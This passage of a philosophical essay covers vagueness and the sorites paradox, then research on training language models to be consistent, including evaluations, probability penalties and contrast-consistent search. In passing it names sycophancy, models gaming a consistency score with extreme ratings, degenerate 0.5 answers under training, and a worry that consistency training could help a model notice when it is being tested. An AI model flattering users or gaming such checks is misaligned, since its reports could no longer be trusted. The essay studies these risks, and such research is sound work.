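So far, the sorites resembles the preface paradox for a book of 1,000 claims. But in the short form, if we are certain that 1,001 grains make a heap and that one grain does not, Adams's rule puts all the doubt on the general principle, so our credence in it must be 0. Even someone only 0.95 sure of each of those claims could not have a credence above 0.1 in the principle.

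Keefe (2021), in *Prefaces, Sorites and Guides to Reasoning*, argues that this undermines the comparison. An author who believes each claim in her book does not believe that they are all true, and given the probabilities, she is right not to. But people who meet the sorites believe the general principle as well as each conditional. The calculation that makes sense of the author's beliefs therefore implies that these people are very confident of something clearly false.

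Edgington answers that the long form is basic and that we should understand the general principle through its instances. Keefe doubts that we come to believe the principle this way. Hardly anyone has considered the step from 237 grains to 236. If we accept that step, we do so because we think one grain is too few to matter, and that reason supports the general principle directly.

Keefe also points out that an author can usually tell how sure she is of a claim, and can take more care when she combines many claims that she slightly doubts. This method fails for vague claims if a claim that seems almost certain can have a verity of 0. An easy reply is that people are often wrong about generalisations.

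The logician George Boolos noticed that this principle also entails absurd conditionals, such as "if 1,001 grains make a heap, then one grain does". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, we may overlook these because we hear the principle as a loose generalisation like "people have ten toes", which allows exceptions. But the paradox still troubles people who know the principle is meant strictly. If it is false, classical logic implies that some number of grains makes a heap while one grain fewer does not, which also seems incredible.

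Someone who notices the conflict therefore has a preface-style defence for believing all 1,000 conditionals, but none for believing the general principle together with the claims about 1,001 grains and one grain.

### Whether there is anything to be uncertain about

Even the defence of the long form assumes that doubt about a borderline case works like doubt about tomorrow's weather. *Vagueness-related Partial Belief and the Constitution of Borderline Cases* (Wright, 2006) gives a reason to question this. If soldiers march past, each slightly shorter than the one before, we can sensibly say that the later ones are less likely to be over 5 feet 10 inches. But saying that they are less likely to be *tall* sounds like a conceptual mistake, since we can see them clearly and no further evidence would help.

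Wright explains Stephen Schiffer's proposal that vagueness involves its own kind of partial belief. In Schiffer's example, someone plucks out Tom Cruise's hairs one at a time while he steadily gains weight, until he is borderline bald and borderline fat. Suppose we are 0.6 confident that he weighs more than 220 pounds and 0.6 confident that he has fewer than 7,000 hairs. If these are independent, we should be only 0.36 confident of both. But someone who is just about willing to call him fat, and just about willing to call him bald, will be equally willing to call him fat and bald, without seeming irrational. Schiffer holds that confidence in a vague conjunction should equal the lower of the confidences in its parts. Small doubts then never add up to a large one, so they can no longer explain the long sorites.

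Schiffer's rule has a problem with combinations of vague and precise claims, because we should be less confident that Donald is old, bald and has an even number of hairs than that he is old and bald. Wright objects instead to Schiffer's attempt to define vagueness by this kind of belief. If a concept's vagueness causes the belief, vagueness cannot consist in having that belief. If the vagueness does not cause it, a neurological disorder could give someone the same kind of belief about whether it will snow tomorrow. This is a good objection to the definition, but it does not affect the example about Tom Cruise.

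Hartry Field takes another approach in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, setting a person's credence in a claim equal to the probability she gives to its being *determinately* true. Suppose she gives a 0.2 chance that Sam is determinately rich, 0.1 that he is determinately not rich, and 0.7 that he is a borderline case. Her credence that he is rich is then 0.2, and her credence that he is not rich is 0.1. These add up to only 0.3, although she is still certain that he is either rich or not rich.

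The three approaches give very different results for someone who is certain that 300 grains are a borderline case, halfway between clear heaps and clear non-heaps.

| Approach | Credence that they make a heap | Credence that they do not | Credence that they either do or do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probability | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Schiffer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Field | 0 | 0 | 1 |

On Field's account, a person can even be certain that some grain makes the difference while having a credence of 0, for each grain, that it does. De Finetti's bettor would take free tickets from her on every grain. She can reply that no ticket will ever clearly win, as the person who doubts classical logic did about the liar.

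Wright is more cautious about ruling out knowledge. In *On Being in a Quandary* (2001), he calls it "a profound mistake" to treat every verdict on a borderline case as defective. If one competent speaker says that 300 grains make a heap and another says they don't, we are not entitled to conclude that either has gone wrong. In *On what it is to be in a quandary*, Greenough describes this as the thesis that such a verdict may, for all we know, be knowledge. Greenough thinks the thesis faces serious problems and prefers a simpler version of Wright's view without it.

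### What the main theories give up

Epistemicists believe that vague words have sharp boundaries that we cannot locate. They reject the general principle and hold that exactly one of the 1,000 conditionals is false. Timothy Williamson explains our ignorance by arguing that knowledge requires a margin for error. If 300 is the smallest number of grains that makes a heap, someone who calls 300 grains a heap is right only by luck, because she would have said the same about 299. The boundary depends on how a great many people use the word, in ways too complicated for anyone to trace.

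An epistemicist can treat the doubts in Edgington's calculation as ordinary doubts about where the boundary lies. A competent speaker can be 0.995 confident of each conditional in the middle and still be certain that one of them is false. Her inconsistent full beliefs are then as reasonable as the preface author's. She goes wrong only if she rounds each small chance down to zero and infers that no grain ever makes a difference.

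Field finds the hidden boundary "beyond belief". Whether a moderately wealthy man is rich does not seem to be a question with an undiscoverable answer, unlike some questions about the inside of a black hole. This is a serious objection to the hidden boundary, although Field's own alternative requires us to give up the ordinary laws of credence.

Supervaluationists say that a vague sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise, and false if it is false on every such way. Suppose we could acceptably set the smallest heap at any number of grains from 201 to 400. The general principle is false on all 200 of these settings, so it is false. "If 300 grains make a heap, then 299 do" is false on only one of them, so it is neither true nor false. It is also true that there is a smallest heap, although no sentence of the form "the smallest heap has n grains" is true.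 Many people find this hard to accept. Keefe, who defends the theory, thinks it explains why the general principle is tempting despite being false, since none of its instances is false.

Keefe advises reasoning only from premises that are true on every setting, unless we have agreed to treat a borderline claim as true for some purpose. A speaker who follows this advice will believe the 800 conditionals outside the borderline region and withhold full belief from the 200 inside it. Her initial inconsistency was understandable, but she should not keep it. One could instead measure how close each conditional is to truth by the share of settings on which it holds, which is 0.995 for the 200 borderline conditionals. Edgington's verities and the epistemicist's credences are the same numbers, so we cannot use the calculation to decide which theory is right.

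Degree theorists usually calculate a complex claim's value from the values of its parts. Kenton Machina gives the general principle the value of its least true instance, 0.995, which fits the principle's appeal very well. But he counts an argument as valid only if its conclusion is never less true than its least true premise, and modus ponens fails that test. If A has a value of 0.5 and B has 0.2, "if A, then B" has a value of 0.7 on his rule, so the conclusion, B, is less true than both premises. Edgington complains that this leaves us "inferentially impotent in the presence of vagueness". Nicholas Smith (not the Smith of the normic theory) keeps modus ponens but gives some of the conditionals a value of only about 0.5, which makes it harder to explain why all the conditionals seem true.

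| Theory | A conditional in the middle | The general principle | Is it reasonable to believe all 1,000 conditionals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | Very probably true | False | Yes, if a credence of 0.995 is enough |
| Supervaluationism | Neither true nor false | False | No |
| Edgington | Verity 0.995 | Verity 0 | Yes, with slight doubts |
| Machina | 0.995 true | 0.995 true | Yes, but modus ponens fails |
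| Nicholas Smith | As low as about 0.5 | About 0.5 | Not those in the middle |

Contextualists try to show that the beliefs do not conflict. Delia Graff Fara argued that the boundary of a vague word shifts with our interests and never lies between the two cases we are comparing. Someone choosing between two cherry trees of almost the same height has no use for distinguishing them, so she treats both as tall or neither as tall. Each conditional is then true while she considers it, but the 1,000 conditionals are never all true at once. Jason Stanley objects that we can state the paradox using the vague word only once, as in "if that is a heap, then that is too, and if that is, then that is", and so on. It is hard to see how a word used only once could change its meaning along the way.

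### Sorensen on beliefs that language requires

Roy Sorensen, another epistemicist, thinks the inconsistency is unavoidable for anyone who speaks a language. Weatherson (2003) describes the argument of Sorensen's book in *Review of "Vagueness and Contradiction"*. To understand "noonish", Sorensen says, a person must believe every conditional such as "if 932 seconds after noon is noonish, so is 933 seconds". One of these conditionals is false purely because of what "noonish" means. Competent speakers must also reject some of the consequences of such conditionals. Beall, in *Vagueness and Contradiction*, another review of the book, gives the example "if 1 is small, then 100 billion is small". Since there are infinitely many sorites arguments, Sorensen concludes that we are bound to believe infinitely many contradictions.

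Sorensen uses "contradiction" to mean any claim that could not be true. He does not think speakers must believe that a pile both is and is not a heap. Graham Priest, who accepts true contradictions about the liar paradox, does believe this of some borderline cases. Sorensen also rejects the general principle, so the inconsistency he defends arises in the long form of the argument.

One of his arguments resembles the defence of Anita's quiz answers, since believing every conditional gives us many true beliefs and one false one. Under the scoring we used for her, believing all 1,000 conditionals about heaps would score 999 − 19 = 980. Another argument resembles the preface paradox. We have all made mistakes in arithmetic, and so have believed things that could not be true. It is reasonable to think that we still believe some such things, and therefore that our beliefs cannot all be true.

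These arguments give better support to the claim that we may believe every conditional than to the claim that we must. Someone who suspended judgement on the 200 conditionals in the middle would score 800, which is worse than 980 but doesn't suggest that she misunderstands "heap". If she thought a false belief was 200 times as bad as a true one is good, suspending judgement would be the better choice. Perhaps competence requires only that we feel drawn to each conditional, as Eklund says about the truth principle. Beall objects that Sorensen takes classical logic for granted, when many people who find sharp boundaries incredible doubt that it applies to vague words. Weatherson gives the example of God, who would presumably know which conditional is false and so would not believe it, and who therefore, on Sorensen's view, could not understand the word "noonish".

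## The case for training models to be consistent about philosophy

Philosophers have discussed the liar and the sorites for more than two thousand years without agreeing on a solution to either, so developers have no answer key for them. Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about rational choice, also has no agreed solution. A very reliable predictor has put a thousand dollars in an open box and either a million dollars or nothing in a closed one. You may take both boxes or only the closed one, and the predictor put the million there only if she expected you to take the closed box alone. Some philosophers would take both boxes, because their choice can't change what is already in the closed one. Others would take only the closed box, because people who do so nearly always leave with a million.

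People who disagree about Newcomb's problem can still agree about which answers are consistent with each other. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about what will happen, and Oesterheld takes it to imply that you should take only the closed box. If so, a model should be at least as confident in that choice as in the theory. A model that gives the theory a credence of 0.7 and the choice 0.4 has made a mistake, whichever side is right. Models can also write related questions and rewordings themselves, so developers could run such checks on a very large scale.

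Developers want models to be good at philosophy partly because people will rely on them to apply familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases. For example, we know roughly what it means for one person to manipulate another, but it is less clear what would count as manipulation by a system that argues far better than any human, and no experiment could settle this. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) add that much of the work on reducing risks from advanced AI depends on arguments about such questions, and that models tend to be worse at tasks whose results nobody can verify.

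In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog argues that humans are likely to make philosophical errors that could deprive the future of most of its value, and that AI models might make fewer. Bentham's Bulldog rates current models above most undergraduates but below doctoral students, and gives about a 60% chance that we could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions.

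### When agreement is evidence of truth

Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself has already worked in subjects where we can check the results. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) describes a group of methods that improved models' reasoning this way. Developers have a model reason through the same question many times and reward it for reaching the same final answer, without needing to know which answer is correct. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) reports that when researchers cut off a model's written reasoning partway and had the model finish it again, it was more likely to repeat its first answer if that answer was correct.

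Such methods help when a model's most common answer is right and do harm when it is wrong. Suppose a model solves a mathematics problem 60% of the time and otherwise makes a variety of mistakes. If training makes it always give its most common answer, it will always be right. But if it is right only 30% of the time and makes one particular mistake 50% of the time, the same training will make it always wrong. Developers can check some of the answers in mathematics to find out which situation they are in, but they usually can't do this in philosophy.

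Forecasting is a useful intermediate case because the outcomes become known only after a model makes its forecasts. Researchers can measure how consistent each forecaster's predictions are with one another, wait for the outcomes, and check whether the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

The laws of probability alone would give us only a weak connection between coherence and accuracy. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 that a candidate will win an election and 0.6 that she will not. Its total squared error, the measure we used for Alice's credences about her promotion, is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whoever wins. Changing both credences to 0.5 would lower the error to 0.50. Credences of 0.9 and 0.1 are also coherent, but their error is 0.02 if the candidate wins and 1.62 if she loses. So removing the incoherence helps very little here compared with knowing something about the election.

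A stronger connection between consistency and accuracy in forecasting would need a common cause, such as careful reasoning that improves both. Oesterheld hopes that training for consistency might similarly lead a model to think philosophical issues through. Researchers could test this in forecasting before anyone relied on it. Bentham's Bulldog describes a more ambitious plan of the same kind from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs to reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuitions or to simplicity. They would then put the philosophical questions to whichever AI did best in mathematics, science and forecasting.

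The plan assumes that good reasoning is much the same in every subject. It could fail in ethics if reaching the right conclusions depends on starting with the right intuitions, because a forecasting contest wouldn't select for those intuitions.

### Oesterheld's experiment

Philosophical views can't be checked against later outcomes, so Oesterheld used expert ratings of arguments instead. The ratings come from LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), a dataset created at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It contains 560 texts that each take a position on a subject such as decision theory, philosophy or the risks of AI, and 1,461 arguments against those positions. According to Epoch AI, experts rated the arguments on seven scales, including strength, correctness and overall quality.

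Rating arguments avoids much of the disagreement about conclusions, because two people who disagree about whether insects are conscious can still agree that a particular objection is bad. However, Cooper personally rated all but 16 of the arguments, so a model's score depends heavily on how closely it agrees with one expert. As a check, four to six people independently rated about 50 of the arguments. Because the human ratings contain some noise, the dataset's creators estimate that even the best possible model ratings would have a correlation of only about 0.85 with them.

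Oesterheld had models produce slightly reworded versions of the arguments and approved 398 of them by hand. He then collected 20 to 40 ratings of each version from each model, because a model's rating can change from one attempt to the next.

This variation makes inconsistency harder to measure. Even if a model treats both versions alike, its average ratings of them will differ a little by chance, and squaring the difference makes every such accident look like inconsistency. Oesterheld therefore subtracts the amount that chance alone would be expected to produce:

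$$(\bar{x} - \bar{y})^2 - \frac{s_x^2 + s_y^2}{n}.$$

Here $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the average ratings of the two versions, $s_x^2$ and $s_y^2$ are the variances of the ratings, and $n$ is the number of ratings of each version. Suppose the averages are 0.62 and 0.58, both variances are 0.02 and $n$ is 25. The squared difference is 0.0016, and the correction is 0.04/25, which is also 0.0016. The estimated inconsistency is therefore zero.

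He combines the results for all the pairs and divides by how much the model's ratings vary overall. He points out that a model could exploit this by giving more extreme ratings.

He compared each model's inconsistency with its error rate, meaning how often it ranked pairs of arguments in a different order from the experts. A positive correlation means that less consistent models tended to make more errors.

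| What Oesterheld varied | Number compared | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, with the same prompt | 32 | 0.38 | 0.030 |
| The prompt and randomness setting of GPT-5 Nano | 116 | 0.24 | 0.0095 |
| The prompt and randomness setting of Claude Haiku 3 | 105 | 0.03 | 0.78 |

The p-value is the probability of getting a correlation at least this far from zero by chance if there were no real correlation. The first result depends on leaving out one model that was about ten times as inconsistent as the next worst. With that model included, the correlation falls to 0.19, which could easily be chance, though a correlation based only on the models' ranks hardly changes, from 0.36 to 0.35. More capable models may also be better at both tasks, in which case the correlation would not show that making a given model more consistent improves its judgment. Even the general pattern has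 exceptions, such as the small model GPT-4.1 Nano, which was among the most consistent.

The comparison of prompts is more useful to a developer because it holds the model fixed, and choosing the prompt that makes a model most consistent is a very crude kind of training. If the relationship is linear, a correlation of 0.24 means that a prompt two standard deviations more consistent than average would lower the expected error by about half a standard deviation. The true relationship may be stronger, because the measurements were so noisy that the confidence intervals for almost all the prompts overlapped. But Oesterheld found almost no correlation for Haiku 3, and could not collect more data because Anthropic had retired the model.

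The experiment tests only whether a model's ratings stay the same when the wording changes, and a model can pass that test while holding conflicting views. The result modestly supports rewarding stable answers, but it is not evidence that penalising a model for conflicting views improves its reasoning.

Oesterheld's team has since built ACCoRD, a test of whether a model's answers logically conflict. For example, one copy of a model might estimate the probability of A and another the probability of "A and B", which should not be higher. Models generated nearly 14,000 such constraints, of 18 types, and the team checked and approved 567 of them. All of them concern probabilities or preferences, so our philosopher with thirty views could satisfy the ones about probabilities without giving up any of her beliefs.

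Cooper and colleagues use ACCoRD to evaluate models and give it 20% of the weight in an overall index, compared with 60% for judging arguments. They argue that we should not by default trust a model's reasoning on questions where it is inconsistent. This claim is much safer than the claim that we should trust a model because it is consistent.

The rest of the index comes from 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory. These have correct answers, and the best score is already 98%. The team leaves out another 130 questions about which decision-theoretic views a model favours. A model can therefore be excellent at working out what each theory recommends in Newcomb's problem even though we can't grade its choice between the theories.

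### Making consistency a training target

Pres and colleagues argue that developers should train for consistency directly, in every subject. One of their main examples is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever a user seems to think. If one user suggests that the flavour enhancer MSG is safe and another suggests that it is harmful, a model may agree with both. Each answer may look acceptable on its own, but someone who compares them can see the problem without knowing whether MSG is harmful.

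A model could also agree with each of two users who hold opposite views about free will. That risk is probably the best reason to train models to be consistent about philosophy. Nobody who defends Makinson's author thinks that her views should depend on who is asking.

Pres and colleagues also expect such training to be practical. It is usually easier to judge whether two answers conflict than to write a good answer, and models can do much of the judging. Developers are running short of new text to train on, but they can always compare more of a model's answers. Models that learned to follow some kinds of instructions also became better at following others, so models that learn to respect some consistency relations might come to respect more of them.

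The same approach can test whether a model's explanations match its behaviour. Suppose a model says a lie was wrong because it broke a promise. We can describe the same lie without the promise and see whether the model's verdict changes. If it doesn't, the promise was probably not the reason. A philosopher could learn a lot from this test without knowing whether the lie was wrong.

Calibration, another of their examples, shows where this approach stops working. They treat it as consistency between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, and they admit that somebody has to know which answers were right. Nobody knows that for Newcomb's problem. A model's confidence could be consistent with all its other answers and still be much too high.

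Pres and colleagues concede several other limits. Training for consistency might make a model too rigid in tasks where the answer should depend on context, and they say the size of this risk is an open question. Earlier attempts to build logical structure into models often brought limited gains and became obsolete as models grew. A persuasive explanation may fool people who are judging whether it is consistent. Strong pressure to behave consistently everywhere might also lead a model to develop a stable picture of itself, which could help it recognise when developers are testing it. Pres and colleagues do not think these concerns are decisive, because a model that describes its own behaviour accurately should be easier to oversee.

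### Self-training inspired by reflective equilibrium

Consistency can also improve without any penalty. Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, trained models on text the models wrote themselves. They based the procedure on reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting principles and judgments about cases until they fit together.

To control exactly what the models read, Betz and Richardson invented a language with 200 names and two relations. We can think of the names as tennis players and the relations as "is taller than" and "is shorter than". They simulated groups of 5, 15 or 25 authors, each with a consistent opinion about how some of the players ranked by height. Each group wrote about 100,000 texts, and the researchers trained 120 models, each on a different group's texts.

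The models were inconsistent even though every author was consistent. Suppose one author ranks three players, from tallest to shortest, as Ana, Bea, Cleo. Another ranks them Bea, Cleo, Ana, and a third Cleo, Ana, Bea. Two of the three authors think that Ana is taller than Bea, two that Bea is taller than Cleo, and two that Cleo is taller than Ana. These majority opinions cannot all be true, a problem known as a discursive dilemma. The models' confidence in a sentence roughly matched the share of authors who accepted it, at least when most authors had an opinion. Some models violated up to one in five of the constraints on such triples.

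The researchers then trained each model on its own writing for 600 steps. At each step, they prompted it with sentences it was confident in, and it continued them into longer texts that tended to draw out their consequences. Sometimes it wrote a conclusion it had previously given a low probability, and training on that conclusion raised that probability. For models trained on 15 authors who disagreed a good deal and expressed only some of their opinions, the rate of violations fell from roughly 15% to less than 4%. More training on the authors' original texts brought no comparable improvement.

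This is encouraging because nobody told the models to avoid contradictions. They became more consistent by drawing out what followed from their answers.

However, the measure that Betz and Richardson used can count coherent credences as violations. It requires the two lowest credences in an inconsistent triple to add up to no more than 1, so 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 break the rule. They add up to 2, which is coherent, as we saw with the three liar claims. The opinions about Ana, Bea and Cleo are another example. Someone who gave each author a one-third chance of being right would have a credence of 2/3 in each majority opinion, which is coherent but breaks the rule.

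Some of the fall from 15% to 4% may therefore have come from models taking sides on questions where they had good reason to be unsure. Most models started more confident than the authors' votes justified. Self-training sharply lowered their confidence, then gradually raised it again, in some cases above what the votes justified. Betz and Richardson suggest that a model may be entitled to this extra confidence after reflection. But the simulation had no true heights, so they could not test whether the models had become more accurate.

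### The web of truth

If the tennis players did have true heights, those heights would form a single order, and any inconsistent set of opinions about them would contain a mistake. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested in 2024 that truth in general has this kind of structure, and that there is "some relatively simple web of truth out there in the world" (quoted in Queloz 2025, *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*). On this view, lies tend not to fit into the web, so a model trained on incomplete and partly false text could use the connections between truths to fill gaps and correct errors.

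Queloz illustrates how this could work with an example from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. A noughts-and-crosses grid contains a single cross. If you know that the cross is not in the top or bottom row, or in the right-hand square of the middle row, you can infer that it is not in the right-hand column. Corrections can work similarly. Several witnesses may agree on a false story, but a detective who keeps investigating will probably find a fact inconsistent with it.

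The same connections can also spread errors. Suppose a model accepts that Paris is in France and that whales are mammals. It should then accept that either Paris is in France or whales are not mammals. If it later becomes convinced that Paris is not in France but still accepts the either-or claim, it will have to conclude that whales are not mammals. Making beliefs consistent improves them only if the model gives up the right ones, so it needs some reliable starting points. Philosophy has far fewer starting points that everyone accepts than geography does.

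Queloz's main objection concerns ethics and politics. Value pluralists hold that there are many distinct values, which sometimes conflict, and that no common scale can settle every conflict. For example, honesty may be a reason to tell a friend something painful while kindness is a reason to keep quiet. Unlike a conflict between two beliefs about geography, a conflict between values may not involve a mistake, and whichever value we choose, we may reasonably regret what we gave up. If pluralists are right, filtering a model's moral views for consistency could make them less accurate.

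One can accept much of this and still penalise contradictions. "Honesty is a reason to tell her" and "kindness is a reason not to" can both be true, so a check that compared the full statements would not flag them. The problem arises if the check drops the reasons and compares only "tell her" with "don't tell her". It would then favour theories on which values never ultimately conflict, such as utilitarianism, which assesses every action by a single measure of value. Whether those theories are right is one of the questions we wanted the model to think about.

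This reply does less to defend the web of truth, because even if all truths about values are consistent, they may not support one another closely enough for a model to work out the missing ones. Queloz thinks that models can still help by listing the conflicting considerations, as the model Kaleido does, but that the person who has to act must decide which matters most.

Pres himself does not think models should always be consistent about ethics. He co-wrote *Why LLMs Should Be Reasonably Morally Inconsistent* (Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues, 2026), which distinguishes six kinds of moral consistency and argues that each has justified exceptions.

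### Whether consistency checks reward only plausibility

Another objection, which applies to all of philosophy, is that whoever decides which answers fit together can only rely on what seems right to them. Consistency checks may therefore be just another way of rewarding plausible answers. People with different starting points have built incompatible philosophies that their followers find highly plausible, and a model could do the same. Bentham's Bulldog similarly worries that careful reflection might make a model's beliefs consistent without correcting the assumptions it started from. Perhaps an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian would reason equally well and never agree.

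The best reply is that some judgments about fit are much more secure than others. Almost everyone who accepts the usual laws of probability would agree that "A and B" can't be more probable than A, whatever they think about insects. But these secure constraints rule out very little. A model could satisfy all of them whether its credence that insects are conscious was 0.9 or 0.1. Constraints that rule out more tend to rest on philosophical assumptions. For instance, anyone who penalises a model for doubting that the liar sentence is either true or not true assumes that classical logic is correct.

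The alternatives also rely on judgments of plausibility. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that philosophers could grade models on how well they reason, and that the best models could then grade their successors. This might work, since people can often recognise better philosophy than they can write, but the graders would still reward arguments that seemed good to them. Developers need to know whether checking consistency adds useful information to these judgments, and whether it still does once models have been trained to be consistent.

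One experiment shows that consistency and judgment do not always improve together under training. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small Google model to argue about moral dilemmas from classic novels. They used a logic solver to confirm that the two duties in each dilemma could not both be fulfilled. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt and compared them in pairs, and answers it judged better argued earned higher rewards. It judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted a tie if the model's preference changed with the order.

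After training, the model became more consistent on a separate set of ambiguous moral scenarios. Reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3% before training. Its answers also sounded more decisive, with many more words like "must" and "should". But its judgment did not improve. Its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it became slightly more likely to accept a user's framing of a problem.

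The experiment rewarded the model for good arguments, as judged by the model itself, so it does not show that rewarding consistency would have the same effect. It also involved only one small model. But it does show that a developer cannot take steadier answers as a sign that a model's moral judgment has improved.

The model also remained inconsistent in a way the order test could not detect. When the researchers presented everyday disputes from each side in turn, it sided with whoever was telling the story in 44.0% of cases, compared with 45.3% before training. Comparing its verdicts on the two versions would have revealed this. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues could not have found the mistakes about fables that way, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

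## What each kind of penalty rewards when a model meets a paradox

Whether a penalty compares verdicts or probabilities matters at least as much for a paradox as it did for the philosopher with thirty views. Take the short form of the sorites: 1,001 grains make a heap, a heap with one grain removed is still a heap, and one grain does not make a heap. Suppose a model gives each claim a probability of 0.85. Each may deserve that much confidence on its own, but the three can't all be true, so coherent probabilities for them can't all be above 2/3. How the model should respond depends on which kind of penalty it faces.

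### Three claims at 0.85

Suppose first that developers use a yes-or-no penalty and put the three claims to the model in separate conversations. If the model says yes to each claim 85% of the time, it says yes to all three in 0.85³, or 61%, of cases, and loses reward each time. If it lowered each rate to 67%, it would still say yes to all three in 30% of cases. Because the chance of three yeses is the product of the three rates, the model can avoid the penalty completely only by always denying at least one particular claim.

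The model can avoid the penalty by denying any of the three claims, and a small initial difference in how often it affirms them can determine which one it denies. If it affirms them at rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.75, lowering the last rate by one percentage point reduces the chance of affirming all three by 0.81 percentage points, while lowering either of the others by the same amount reduces it by only 0.68. The penalty therefore most strongly discourages the claim that the model already affirms least often, although a slightly lower rate is a poor reason to deny a claim outright.

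A probability penalty has a different effect. For three claims like these, the profit that a bettor can guarantee is

$$L(p) = \max\Big(0,\ \frac{p_1+p_2+p_3-2}{3}\Big).$$

If the model gives each of the three claims a probability of 0.85, a bettor can sell it a third of a $1 ticket on each. The bettor collects 85 cents and pays out at most 67 cents, because at least one claim is false, so the guaranteed profit is about $0.183. Lowering each probability to 0.667 reduces that profit to zero. Dragonevskiy uses a known theorem that the guaranteed profit equals the distance from the model's probabilities to the nearest coherent ones, measured by the largest change to any one of them. By that measure, no smaller change would eliminate the profit. The change also reduces the model's squared error, whichever of the claims are false.

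However, the penalty is zero for any three probabilities that add up to 2 or less, such as 0.95, 0.6 and 0.45, or 1, 1 and 0, or 0.5 for all three. The model has to become less confident overall, but it doesn't have to resolve the paradox.

A paraphrase penalty changes nothing here, as long as the model gives each claim 0.85 however the developers word it.

Suppose developers combine the probability penalty with a reward for confidence, such as the sum of the squared distances of the three probabilities from 0.5. Among coherent answers, this reward is highest when every probability is 0 or 1. There are seven such answers, one for each combination of true and false except all three true. Those closest to the model's starting probabilities have two 1s and one 0, so the model has an incentive to become certain that two claims are true and the other is false.

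The table compares five possible answers. It assumes that a model forced to choose answers yes to any claim it rates above 0.5. The last column assumes that exactly one claim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one.

| Probabilities | Guaranteed profit for a bettor | Reward for confidence | Yes-or-no answers | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85, 0.85, 0.85 | 0.183 | 0.37 | Inconsistent | 0.77 |
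| 0.667, 0.667, 0.667 | 0 | 0.08 | Inconsistent | 0.67 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | Depends on how it breaks ties | 0.75 |
| 0.95, 0.6, 0.45 | 0 | 0.22 | Consistent | 0.80 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.75 | Consistent | 1.33 |

The answer with the lowest expected error, 0.667 for each of the three claims, still fails the yes-or-no test. The answer 1, 1 and 0 does best on every penalty and reward, but it has the highest expected error, well above that of the model's original incoherent answer. This would change if the model had a good argument against a particular claim. Epistemicists and supervaluationists think that the general principle about removing a grain is false. If they are right, a model that gave that principle 0 and the other two claims 1 would make no error. But the reward for confidence is the same whether or not the model has such an argument.

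### Answering 0.5 to everything

A model can also satisfy the pure probability penalty by answering 0.5 to each of the heap claims and to each of their negations. Developers can sometimes prevent this by asking about three or more mutually exclusive answers. If a model gives 0.5 to each of "the smallest heap has at most 300 grains", "it has 301 to 600" and "it has more than 600", the probabilities add up to 1.5, and a bettor can profit. But the model could then answer 1/3 to each, which is just as uninformative.

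Something like this has happened in training. Dragonevskiy trained a small language model both to give correct answers about real-world facts and to reduce the profit a bettor could make from its probabilities. In two of the four runs, the model became more coherent but less accurate, and its accuracy on short chains of reasoning fell to chance. Some collapsed models assigned everything a probability of 0.5, and others gave extreme probabilities that were consistent with each other but had little to do with the facts.

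Dragonevskiy then added a term that rewarded accurate probabilities for claims whose truth was known, and reduced the weight on the bettor's profit. Eight of ten runs now met his standard for avoiding collapse, and the models were about as accurate on facts as models trained without the penalty. Developers cannot write such a term for the heap claims, because nobody can tell them which one is false. They would have to hope that accuracy on ordinary facts carried over to those claims.

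The bettor in these experiments could combine only two answers at a time. Any two of the heap claims can be true together, so the bettor would find no problem with 0.85 for all three. In general, if a set of claims is inconsistent only when all of them are taken together, a check must cover the whole set to find the inconsistency. Checking larger groups takes a lot of computation, but pairs are unlikely to be enough, since Andrews and Sarkar found more incoherence in models' forecasts when the events had richer logical relationships.

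A check on groups of three would find the conflict in the short sorites and in the liar, but would miss the one among the 101 beliefs of an author who expects an error in her book. This is lucky, because the argument from accuracy defends only large inconsistent sets. A developer who asked about the whole book could still penalise the author.

### Contrast-consistent search

Researchers have combined consistency with confidence since at least 2022. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wanted to find out what a model represents as true, even when it writes something false. They made two copies of each yes-or-no question, one answered "Yes" and the other "No", and recorded the model's internal activations as it processed each copy. They then trained a probe, a simple formula that turns activations into a probability that the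 answer is correct.

Let $p_i^+$ be the probe's probability for the "Yes" version of question $i$, and $p_i^-$ its probability for the "No" version. The method, contrast-consistent search, chooses the probe that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\big(p_i^+ - (1-p_i^-)\big)^2 + \min\big(p_i^+,\,p_i^-\big)^2\Big].$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by assigning 0.5 to every statement, so Burns and colleagues added the second term, which is zero only if one of the probabilities is zero. They note that we can read this second term as the law of excluded middle.

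Contrast-consistent search trains only the probe and leaves the model's answers unchanged, so it could not make a model settle a paradox. But a penalty on a model's answers could use the same two terms, and we can work out what they would reward if someone asked whether the liar sentence is true.

| View of the liar sentence | "It is true" | "It is not true" | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total |
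|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical and undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Classical and certain of one answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kripke's three values | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
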